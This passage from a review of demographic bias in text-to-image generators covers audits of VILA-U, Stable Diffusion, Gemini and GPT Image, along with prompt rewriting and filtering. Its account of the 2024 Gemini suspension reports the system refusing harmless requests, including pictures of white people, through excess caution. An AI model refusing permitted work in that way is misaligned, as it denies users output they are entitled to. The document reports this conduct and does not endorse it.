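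Guidance may be the most important difference between the models in the early comparison. Cho and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 7.5 and Karlo at 4 and 8 in its two main stages. For minDALL-E they list top-k and top-p sampling but no guidance. Pfrommer and colleagues solved a simplified case in which a scale of 7.5 turned a 70:30 split into 92:8. Guidance that strong could therefore produce the whole gap between minDALL-E and Stable Diffusion, even if both had learned the same proportions.

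This could also explain part of the reversal, since developers now commonly use guidance with autoregressive models. To test it, researchers could run a model such as Janus at several guidance scales, starting at w = 1, and count the men and women in the images from each. Images made at w = 1 might be too poor to label reliably, so the test would need human reviewers as well as a classifier.

HEIM's results for Safe Stable Diffusion give a rough indication of how much sampling can affect gender bias. This model adds guidance that steers pictures away from sexual, violent and other unsafe content. Its gender win rate was 0.44 at the weak setting and 0.46 at the medium setting, but 0.88 at the strong setting, about the same as the average autoregressive model's. Stronger guidance therefore raised the win rate by as much as the average difference between the two families. Lee and colleagues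 suggest that suppressing sexual content may have reduced the gender skew.

Fine-tuning had effects of a similar size. Dreamlike Diffusion and Redshift Diffusion, both fine-tuned on art, had gender win rates of 0.06 and 0.16, compared with 0.58 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Openjourney's rate rose from 0.26 in its first version to 0.76 in its second. The unified models have also had further training, so we can't attribute their skew to next-token prediction alone.

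### Where the skew arises in VILA-U

Liu and colleagues also tried to find out which part of a unified model causes the bias. They examined VILA-U, which consists of an image tokeniser and a language model that generates the image tokens.

They first tested the tokeniser by passing a balanced set of real faces through its encoder and training a simple linear classifier to predict each person's gender from the resulting vectors. The classifier was highly accurate, so the encoder had kept information about gender. When a prompt named a group, as in "Asian professor", the pictures also nearly always showed that group. They concluded that the tokeniser was unlikely to be the source of the bias.

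The conclusion is sound for gender stereotypes about occupations, because the tokeniser has no access to the prompt. The test is weaker evidence about skin tone, because a classifier could still tell the groups apart accurately if the tokeniser made every dark face two tones lighter.

For the language model, Liu and colleagues compared the image tokens from a neutral prompt with those from prompts that named a group. They measured the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

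JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of token probabilities, P and Q, is the average of their KL divergences from their mean. It is zero when P and Q are identical. Suppose that a hair token is "short" in 90% of pictures for "firefighter", 98% for "male firefighter" and 20% for "female firefighter". The neutral prompt's divergence is then 0.015 from the male version and 0.275 from the female one.

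In VILA-U, the neutral tokens were closest to those for the group that dominated the finished pictures. Liu and colleagues concluded in the first version of the paper that the bias came mainly from the language model. They wrote more cautiously in the abstract published at the NeurIPS conference that the language model "appears to be a primary origin" of the bias.

This result was almost certain because the decoder builds the picture from the tokens alone. If 95% of the pictures for an occupation show men, and the decoder doesn't change anyone's gender, the tokens must already resemble those for men.

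"Language model" is also a broad term here. It covers the whole network that processes the prompt and predicts the image tokens, including everything the network learned from pictures. The audit therefore can't show whether the stereotypes came from written text or captioned images. In Stable Diffusion, the equivalent finding would be that the skew arises somewhere in the text encoder and denoiser rather than in the autoencoder, which would not explain why unified models score higher.

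A second experiment makes written associations look less important. Liu and colleagues gave each model an empty image and asked for the gender of a person in a given occupation, with "unknown" as one of the options. Most models still tended to name a gender. Janus often answered "unknown", yet its pictures were among the most skewed. A model can therefore avoid a stereotype in its answers but reproduce it in its pictures, even though the same weights produce both.

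Shen and colleagues show why a successful repair doesn't reveal the cause either. They fine-tuned different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards equal shares:

| Part fine-tuned | Gender RD |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Five learned tokens placed before the prompt | 0.24 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 |
| Denoiser | 0.22 |
| Text encoder and denoiser | 0.17 |

Each part could correct most of the skew by itself, so reducing the bias by retraining a language model doesn't prove that the bias began there. The scores may also be unreliable, because the fine-tuned denoiser became better at producing faces that the classifier labelled as one gender but people saw as the other.

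### Balanced preference training

Liu and colleagues then retrained VILA-U to draw demographic groups more evenly. They used FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model, to generate 10,000 pictures from 1,000 occupation prompts for each of six groups: men, women, and White, Black, Asian and Indian people. They paired these pictures with neutral prompts, so that the same description of a nurse was matched with pictures of both men and women.

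The training had two stages. First they fine-tuned the model on the balanced pictures with the ordinary next-token loss. They then used a loss that penalises any preference between pictures of two groups, A and B:

L = log[1 + (σ(log OR) − ½)²]

OR is the model's odds of generating picture A divided by its odds of generating picture B, where the odds of a picture with probability p are p/(1 − p). The function σ turns the logarithm of this ratio into a number between 0 and 1. If the odds are equal, σ is 0.5 and the loss is zero. If the odds of A are nine times those of B, σ is 0.9 and the loss is log 1.16, or 0.15. The loss is the same if the odds of B are nine times those of A.

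The next table shows the results for VILA-U. The fine-tuning row shows results after only the first stage of training, and the balanced preference row shows results after both. The first two result columns come from training that targeted gender or race alone, and the last two from training that targeted both together.

| Method | Gender RD, gender only | Race RD, race only | Gender RD, both | Race RD, both |
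|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Asking for diversity in the prompt | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced pictures | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Balanced preference training | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Most of the improvement came from the balanced pictures. The extra loss lowered the gender score by only 0.02 when gender was the only target, and the race score was slightly worse than with fine-tuning alone. With both targets, the extra loss improved the race score but worsened the gender score. It most clearly improved a standard score for picture quality and variety, which rose from 1.85 to 2.10 in the gender experiment. Another quality score stayed at 0.77, below the original model's 0.84.

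Correcting gender bias alone did not reduce racial bias. VILA-U's racial bias score rose from 0.48 to 0.50, the maximum, so nearly every picture showed the same racial group.

Training the model to recognise gender and race in the same pictures lowered the gender score only slightly, to 0.83. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned TokenFlow on balanced pictures, and its gender score fell from 0.84 to 0.55. This improvement was smaller than VILA-U's, but it shows that balanced pictures can help more than one unified model.

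Training aimed at gender lowered VILA-U's score from 0.89 to 0.25, and Stable Diffusion 1.5's score fell from 0.67 to 0.23 with the method of Shen and colleagues. In both models, the dominant gender then made up about 62% of the pictures for an average occupation. VILA-U's autoregressive design therefore didn't prevent it from reaching nearly the same balance as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Variation among diffusion models

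If diffusion itself determined the skew, diffusion models should produce similar group shares. Gupta and Brown tested this in *Newer Is Not Fairer* by comparing four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations with five prompt wordings. They generated 8,000 pictures in total, using the same random seeds, a guidance scale of 7.5 and 30 steps for every model.

| Model | Men in all pictures | Gender MAD | Variation between wordings | White people |
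|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 0.289 | 9.6 points | 56.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 0.315 | 12.0 points | 57.1% |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 0.325 | 12.0 points | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 0.291 | 13.3 points | 62.0% |

The share of men rose until SDXL and then fell by 11 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, while the average skew fell only to about its original level. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed more women mainly in jobs that women usually hold. Men made up 65.5% of SDXL's pictures for the ten historically female occupations and 45.2% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's. Men also made up 98% of the pilots in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's pictures, up from between 80% and 88% in the earlier versions.

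The test isn't perfectly fair, even with fixed settings. Gupta and Brown generated every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, half of SDXL's usual width and height, which may have affected that model's pictures or their labels. The same guidance scale can also have a stronger effect in one model than in another. Because the models also differ in their data and text encoders, we can't tell from this experiment what caused each change.

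Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a MAD of 0.289 here and 0.335 in the study by Shen and colleagues. The same model's MAD can therefore differ by about 0.05 when researchers choose different occupations, prompts and classifiers. Differences of that size between separate studies shouldn't count as evidence about architecture, but the difference between minDALL-E and Janus is about five times as large.

Gupta and Brown also generated 100 pictures with OpenAI's GPT-image-1. Men made up about 70% of them, compared with 84.5% for the same occupations in the four Stable Diffusion models. This is weak evidence that autoregressive models stereotype less. Gupta and Brown chose the five occupations because they had been the most stereotyped in Stable Diffusion's pictures, so almost any other model would probably have looked better on them. They also used only 20 pictures per occupation and one prompt wording.

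Even the direction of the gender skew varies among diffusion models. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compares six of them on hospital professions. Qwen-Image and SDXL drew mostly men, while FLUX.1-dev drew mostly women in most roles. Changing the prompt's wording had almost no effect on Qwen-Image but a strong effect on FLUX.1-dev, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

The largest survey of diffusion models doesn't measure demographic groups at all. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They asked each one for pictures of 100 random objects and generated three pictures per object. By bias they meant a tendency to add things that the prompt didn't mention, leave out things that it did, or return to the same few subjects. They combined three measures into one score:

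B = −[ln D + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M)]

D is higher when the unrequested objects are more evenly distributed. H measures the mismatch between the objects in the prompt and those in the picture, and M is the fraction of pictures in which a classifier can't find the requested object. Lower values of B mean less bias. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has D = 11.73, H = 0.562 and M = 0, which gives B = −1.64.

| Kind of model | Average score | Standard deviation |
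|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | −1.60 | 0.31 |
| Photorealistic | −1.59 | 0.29 |
| Art | −1.16 | 0.79 |
| Animation and anime | −1.15 | 1.13 |

Scores varied much more among art and animation models than among general-purpose models. Many of the art and animation models add particular characters or styles to every picture, often because their developers intended this. The worst, an animation model, failed to show the requested object in 79% of its pictures. Vice and colleagues also found that general-purpose models improved over time, while art and animation models became more biased.

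The survey shows how much fine-tuning can make models of the same family differ, but it can't show how much fine-tuning changes the shares of men and women in the images they generate.

### Comparing the families on the same images

ImageNet comes closest to allowing a comparison on equal data, because developers of both families train models on its photographs and category labels. These models don't process written captions, so differences between text encoders don't affect the comparison either. Recall is the useful score here, and it falls when a model generates nothing similar to some of the real photographs.

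Large diffusion and autoregressive models seem to lose similar amounts of the variety in their training images. Published recall, a measure of this variety, is about 0.57 for DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer, and about 0.59 for the largest version of VAR, an autoregressive model. Reward training can have a larger effect, since it lowered the recall of the smallest LlamaGen by several times the difference between those two models.

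Recall measures whether a kind of picture appears at all, but not how often. If half of the real photographs show women and a model draws women only 5% of the time, recall can still be perfect, provided the model's pictures of women are varied enough to resemble all the photographs of women. Recall also depends on the guidance scale, and developers usually choose the scale that gives the best FID.

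Another reason ImageNet is a poor test of stereotypes is that most of its categories are animals and objects, and it has no captions that connect people with jobs or traits. Two models could cover its photographs equally well and still respond very differently to the prompt "a photo of an engineer".

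## What audits of commercial image generators show

An outside audit that counts the people in pictures from ChatGPT or Gemini measures the effect of the whole product, not just its image model. A language model may rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it, and filters may block the request or the finished picture.

### From request to picture

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes these parts in unusual detail. At launch, a request made in ChatGPT went through four stages:

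1. Classifiers and lists of blocked terms screened the conversation, and ChatGPT could refuse the request.
2. ChatGPT wrote a more detailed prompt, which left out the names of public figures and described people more specifically.
3. DALL·E 3 generated a picture from the new prompt.
4. Another set of classifiers checked the picture and could block it. If one of them flagged sexual content, the system generated the picture again while steering away from such content.

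OpenAI had already intervened in this way with DALL·E 2. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts, such as "firefighter", that don't specify race or gender. In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked White, female and young. OpenAI responded by changing the instructions ChatGPT followed when it rewrote prompts. The Decoder's *Nach diesen Regeln generiert OpenAIs DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT eure KI-Bilder* quotes these instructions, which required ChatGPT to state every person's descent and gender and not to give everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. OpenAI shows pictures for "A portrait of a veterinarian" from before and after the change, but gives no counts. The change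 raised OpenAI's internal score for how well the system followed its guidelines from 60.8 to 64.0. A second rewrite by another language model would have raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI left that out to keep the system fast and simple. Early versions also rewrote prompts too heavily, sometimes adding people to scenes that had none.

Prompts sent through the programming interface (API) instead of ChatGPT may also be rewritten. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, developers report that the API rewrote their prompts, which one of them had discovered by accident.

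### One prompt, several rewriters

Suppose an image model draws men for 90% of requests for "a photo of an engineer", and always follows a prompt that names a gender. If the rewriter names a gender in a fraction r of requests, and chooses "man" in a fraction m of those, the share of men that users see is

S = (1 − r) × 0.9 + r × m

The image model stays the same in every row of this table:

| What the rewriter does | Men in the pictures |
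|---|---|
| Leaves the prompt alone | 90% |
| Names a gender in half of the requests, men and women equally | 70% |
| Names a gender in every request, men and women equally | 50% |
| Names a gender in every request, "man" 95% of the time | 95% |

An outside tester who finds that 70% of the people in a product's images are men can't tell whether the product is the one in the second row or one that has no rewriter and an image model that produces 70% men.

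Rewriting a prompt can also change the shares of men and women in the images without naming a gender. *Beyond the Prompt*, by Plitsis and colleagues, reports that in open models with fixed weights, adding "corporate" to portrait prompts produced more men and adding "beautiful" produced more women.

Filters usually have less effect. If a model generates equal numbers of pictures of men and women, and the filter blocks 10% of those of women but 2% of those of men, women still make up 48% of the pictures users see.

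### Two companies' default person

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri of the University of Bologna compared Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using the versions available in late January 2026. He gave both models four prompts with nearly the same meaning, each ending in "photorealistic". He generated 400 pictures per prompt with each model, 3,200 in all, so the sampling error for each prompt and model is at most about 5 percentage points. He used DeepFace to label the faces.

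| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The two products default to opposite genders. The total for GPT Image 1.5 understates its skew, because the women drawn for "someone" offset the men drawn for the other prompts. On average across prompts, each prompt's dominant gender made up 82% of GPT Image 1.5's pictures and 94% of Gemini's.

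DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people from Gemini and 97% of those from GPT Image 1.5 as White. It labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black. But the skin-tone measurements don't fully match these labels. On the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types from pale to dark, 71% of Gemini's pictures of "a person" were type III or darker, compared with 6% of GPT Image 1.5's. Balestri suggests that makeup and warm colouring darkened the measured skin of Gemini's women. DeepFace may also have labelled some people with medium skin as White, since it was less reliable on race than on gender in an earlier test with generated faces.

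Balestri also suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias, but an instruction to vary people would be unlikely to produce 99% women and no Black people. Training on human preferences would explain the results better, because Mannering and colleagues found that it can make faces younger, more feminine and whiter. The people in Gemini's images had an average apparent age of 26.5, about five years younger than those in GPT Image 1.5's. Image counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

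### Thirteen generators and 75 jobs

Contreras tested 13 commercial models in July and August 2025 on 75 jobs, 25 stereotyped as male, 25 as female and 25 as neither. Each model generated one picture per job, and a language model classified each picture by whether it showed a man. Its classifications matched a human's on 135 of 140 pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures showing men for six of the models.

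| Model | Male-stereotyped jobs | Female-stereotyped jobs | Other jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recraft V3 | 100% | 24% | 96% | 73% |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] | 100% | 28% | 80% | 69% |
| GPT Image 1 | 96% | 16% | 88% | 67% |
| Imagen 4 | 96% | 16% | 44% | 52% |
| Nova Canvas | 64% | 37.5% | 44% | 49% |
| Gen-4 | 96% | 4% | 40% | 47% |

Runway's Gen-4 showed a balanced mix of men and women across all its pictures, but it separated men's jobs from women's more sharply than any other model. GPT Image 1 followed the stereotypes closely here, although it was less skewed than older Stable Diffusion models in the small test by Gupta and Brown.

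Amazon's Nova Canvas came nearest to equal shares, which Contreras thinks is most likely because Amazon rewrites prompts or filters the results. The gap between its pictures for men's and women's jobs was 26.5 points. This was not statistically significant, but 24 or 25 pictures per group are too few to rule out a real gap, so Nova Canvas may still stereotype. Another Amazon model, Titan Image Generator v2, refused nine of the 75 prompts, mostly those about authority figures, so its score for men's jobs is based on only 16 pictures.

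Across all the models, the share of men in images of male-stereotyped jobs was 11.9 points above the US workforce figure and 8.5 points above the global one. In images of female-stereotyped jobs, it was 5.6 points below the US figure and 2.9 points below the global one, differences small enough to be due to chance. Contreras had four language models look up the workforce figures and took the median, so some of those figures may be wrong.

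*BAFIS* (2026) compares a different set of models with German employment statistics and finds no such excess. Every model except Playground v2.5 showed a smaller share of men in technical and engineering jobs than the German statistics do. The comparison is approximate because the statistics cover whole sectors, while the prompts name 151 separate occupations. Even so, whether a generator exaggerates the real workforce depends partly on which country's workforce it is compared with.

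### Photos, storyboards and comics

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) tests who gets the embarrassing role in a scene, which counting faces doesn't reveal. It uses short descriptions of two people that leave the roles open. In one, a grandfather and grandson try to book a cab, and one of them struggles with the app. A picture counts as biased if the grandfather is struggling, counter-biased if the grandson is, and neutral if it's unclear who is.

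The researchers took 70 such situations in English and 70 in Korean from BBG, an existing test of bias in written stories. The situations cover age, disability, gender, appearance, race and nationality, religion, and social class. Four commercial models from OpenAI and Google and two open models, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, turned each one into a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. The researchers labelled the roughly 2,400 pictures themselves, because an automatic judge's labels matched theirs on only about 70% of the commercial models' pictures.

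In the commercial models, 25.9% of the photos were biased. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes, but their detailed results support a different reading. The next table averages the four commercial models' rates over both languages, so its figures differ slightly from the published totals.

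| Format | Biased | Counter-biased | Neutral | Biased, as a share of non-neutral pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 26% | 11% | 62% | 70% |
| Storyboard | 37% | 25% | 38% | 59% |
| Comic | 44% | 37% | 18% | 54% |

A comic has to show who does what, so few comics are neutral. Biased pictures were more common among comics than among photos, but counter-biased ones increased even more. When photos showed who did what, they matched the stereotype 70% of the time, compared with 54% for comics. The comic format therefore made stereotypes more visible without making the models more likely to follow them when assigning roles.

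The stories contained bias that these labels miss. Pictures of a truck driver failing to help at an event showed confusion and incompetence, while pictures of an optometrist failing to help showed a busy schedule. Some pictures included text meant to disclaim the stereotype, such as a statement that an employer had turned down a job applicant "not only because of his facial tattoos".

FLUX.1-dev and SDXL produced neutral pictures 93.6% of the time, mainly because they didn't follow the prompts well enough to show the situation described. Their low bias rates therefore don't show that the models are fair or that diffusion has any advantage.

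### Asking for diversity

Users can try changing the prompt themselves, as a rewriter would. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) gave five models plain prompts such as "A CEO in an office", then the same prompts with a request to avoid stereotypes and "ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch". They generated ten pictures for each combination of model, job and prompt, and people labelled them. The table shows the percentage of women in the pictures without and with the request.

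| Model | CEO | Software engineer | Nurse | Athlete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70 → 100 | 60 → 100 | 30 → 29 | 90 → 71 |
| Imagen 4 | 50 → 90 | 0 → 90 | 100 → 40 | 40 → 100 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 0 → 43 | 100 → 100 | 40 → 22 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Grok-2 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 10 |

The request changed Grok-2's pictures of CEOs and software engineers from all men to all women. With ten pictures per cell, the margin of error is about 31 points at an even split, but a change from 0 to 100 is too large to be chance. The overall skew barely changed, with gender MAD across all five jobs, including teacher, falling from 0.50 to 0.48.

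The wording of the request helps explain this. It specifies diversity "across the batch", but the sample code that Raza and colleagues published generates one picture at a time. A model drawing one CEO has no record of the previous nine. It can draw someone who goes against the stereotype, but if it does so every time, the batch becomes uniform again. A rewriter can avoid this by choosing the gender at random for each picture or by planning several pictures together.

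DALL·E 3 had probably rewritten even the plain prompts. The nurses it drew were mostly men, and 60 to 100% of the people in each job looked Asian, although OpenAI found that the system drew mostly White people before the company changed the prompt rewriting. The "before" figures for DALL·E 3 therefore can't serve as a baseline for the image model.

### The suspension of Gemini's pictures of people

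In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people because it diversified them too readily. The feature had been available for about three weeks when users began sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gemini also seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024). SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) reported Google's apology on 23 February.

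Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google said it hadn't meant Gemini to refuse to draw people of any particular group.

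Raghavan distinguishes the Gemini app from Imagen 2, the model that generated the images, and attributes the fault to the app's feature. He doesn't say whether "tuning" meant added instructions, rewritten prompts or further training. Added instructions are the most likely explanation, because a general rule like the one OpenAI gave ChatGPT would produce this error if it applied to Vikings as well as football players.

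Gemini's image models generate people again, and by January 2026 the one Balestri tested had the opposite problem: almost everyone it depicted was labelled White. The two episodes show how far a company's default can move in two years, but not a change in a single system, because Balestri tested a newer model and used Google's API rather than the app.

OpenAI's language models now have more influence on the picture than they did in 2023. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that develops a basic prompt before generation. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to produce forbidden content, 22.0% of the pictures broke the rules in standard mode and 6.7% in thinking mode, before filtering. The company attributes the drop to training the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. Rewriting prompts this way could also change who appears in a picture of an engineer. The system card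 for DALL·E 3 discussed demographic bias at length, but the cards for versions 2.0 and 2.5 of ChatGPT Images report no test of it.

### What outsiders can learn about architecture

Auditors sometimes don't know which types of model they are comparing. Raza and colleagues classed DALL·E 3 as autoregressive, but OpenAI mentions "the diffusion sampling process" when describing how the model avoids sexual content. Companies have disclosed less about newer models, and Google hasn't explained how Gemini turns a prompt into pixels. Outside researchers have considered possible designs for GPT-4o's generator, as in *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), but these guesses are weak evidence for claims about the design's effects.

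Knowing a model's design wouldn't be enough to explain its results either. FLUX1.1 [pro] belongs to a family of flow-matching models, and GPT Image 1 is the API version of a generator that OpenAI calls autoregressive. In Contreras's test, their results for the three kinds of job differed by one, three and two pictures out of 25. Imagen 4, from a line that began with a diffusion model, drew nine fewer men than FLUX1.1 [pro] in the jobs with no stereotype. The rewriter, the training data or the guidance scale could produce a difference that large between two models probably of the same family, or results that similar from models of different families.

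To separate these influences, auditors would first need the text that the image model actually receives, and a way to switch the rewriting off. They could then divide the total bias in two, as Kim and colleagues did for guidance:

S − T = (S − S₀) + (S₀ − T)

S is a group's share of the images from the finished product, S₀ is its share when the image model gets the user's own words, and T is the target share. In the second row of the engineer example, with a target of 50%, the image model contributes 40 points of bias and the rewriter removes 20. Auditors would also need to know how many pictures of each group the filters blocked, since outsiders see only the ones that passed.

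This division is harder to make when one model handles both the text and the image. GPT-4o's image generation is "embedded natively" in the language model, in OpenAI's words, so the earlier conversation can influence a picture without a separate rewritten prompt. A fair test would need a mode that starts with an empty conversation and generates the picture without planning it first.

S₀ would still combine the effects of the architecture with those of the data, the text encoder, the sampling settings and further training. If auditors could control the guidance scale, they could measure the effect of that sampling setting directly, and a searchable sample of the training captions would let them estimate bias amplification. They would also need continued access to old versions, because they can't repeat a test on a model that its developer has withdrawn. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already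 lists ChatGPT Images 2.6, which is newer than any model in these audits.
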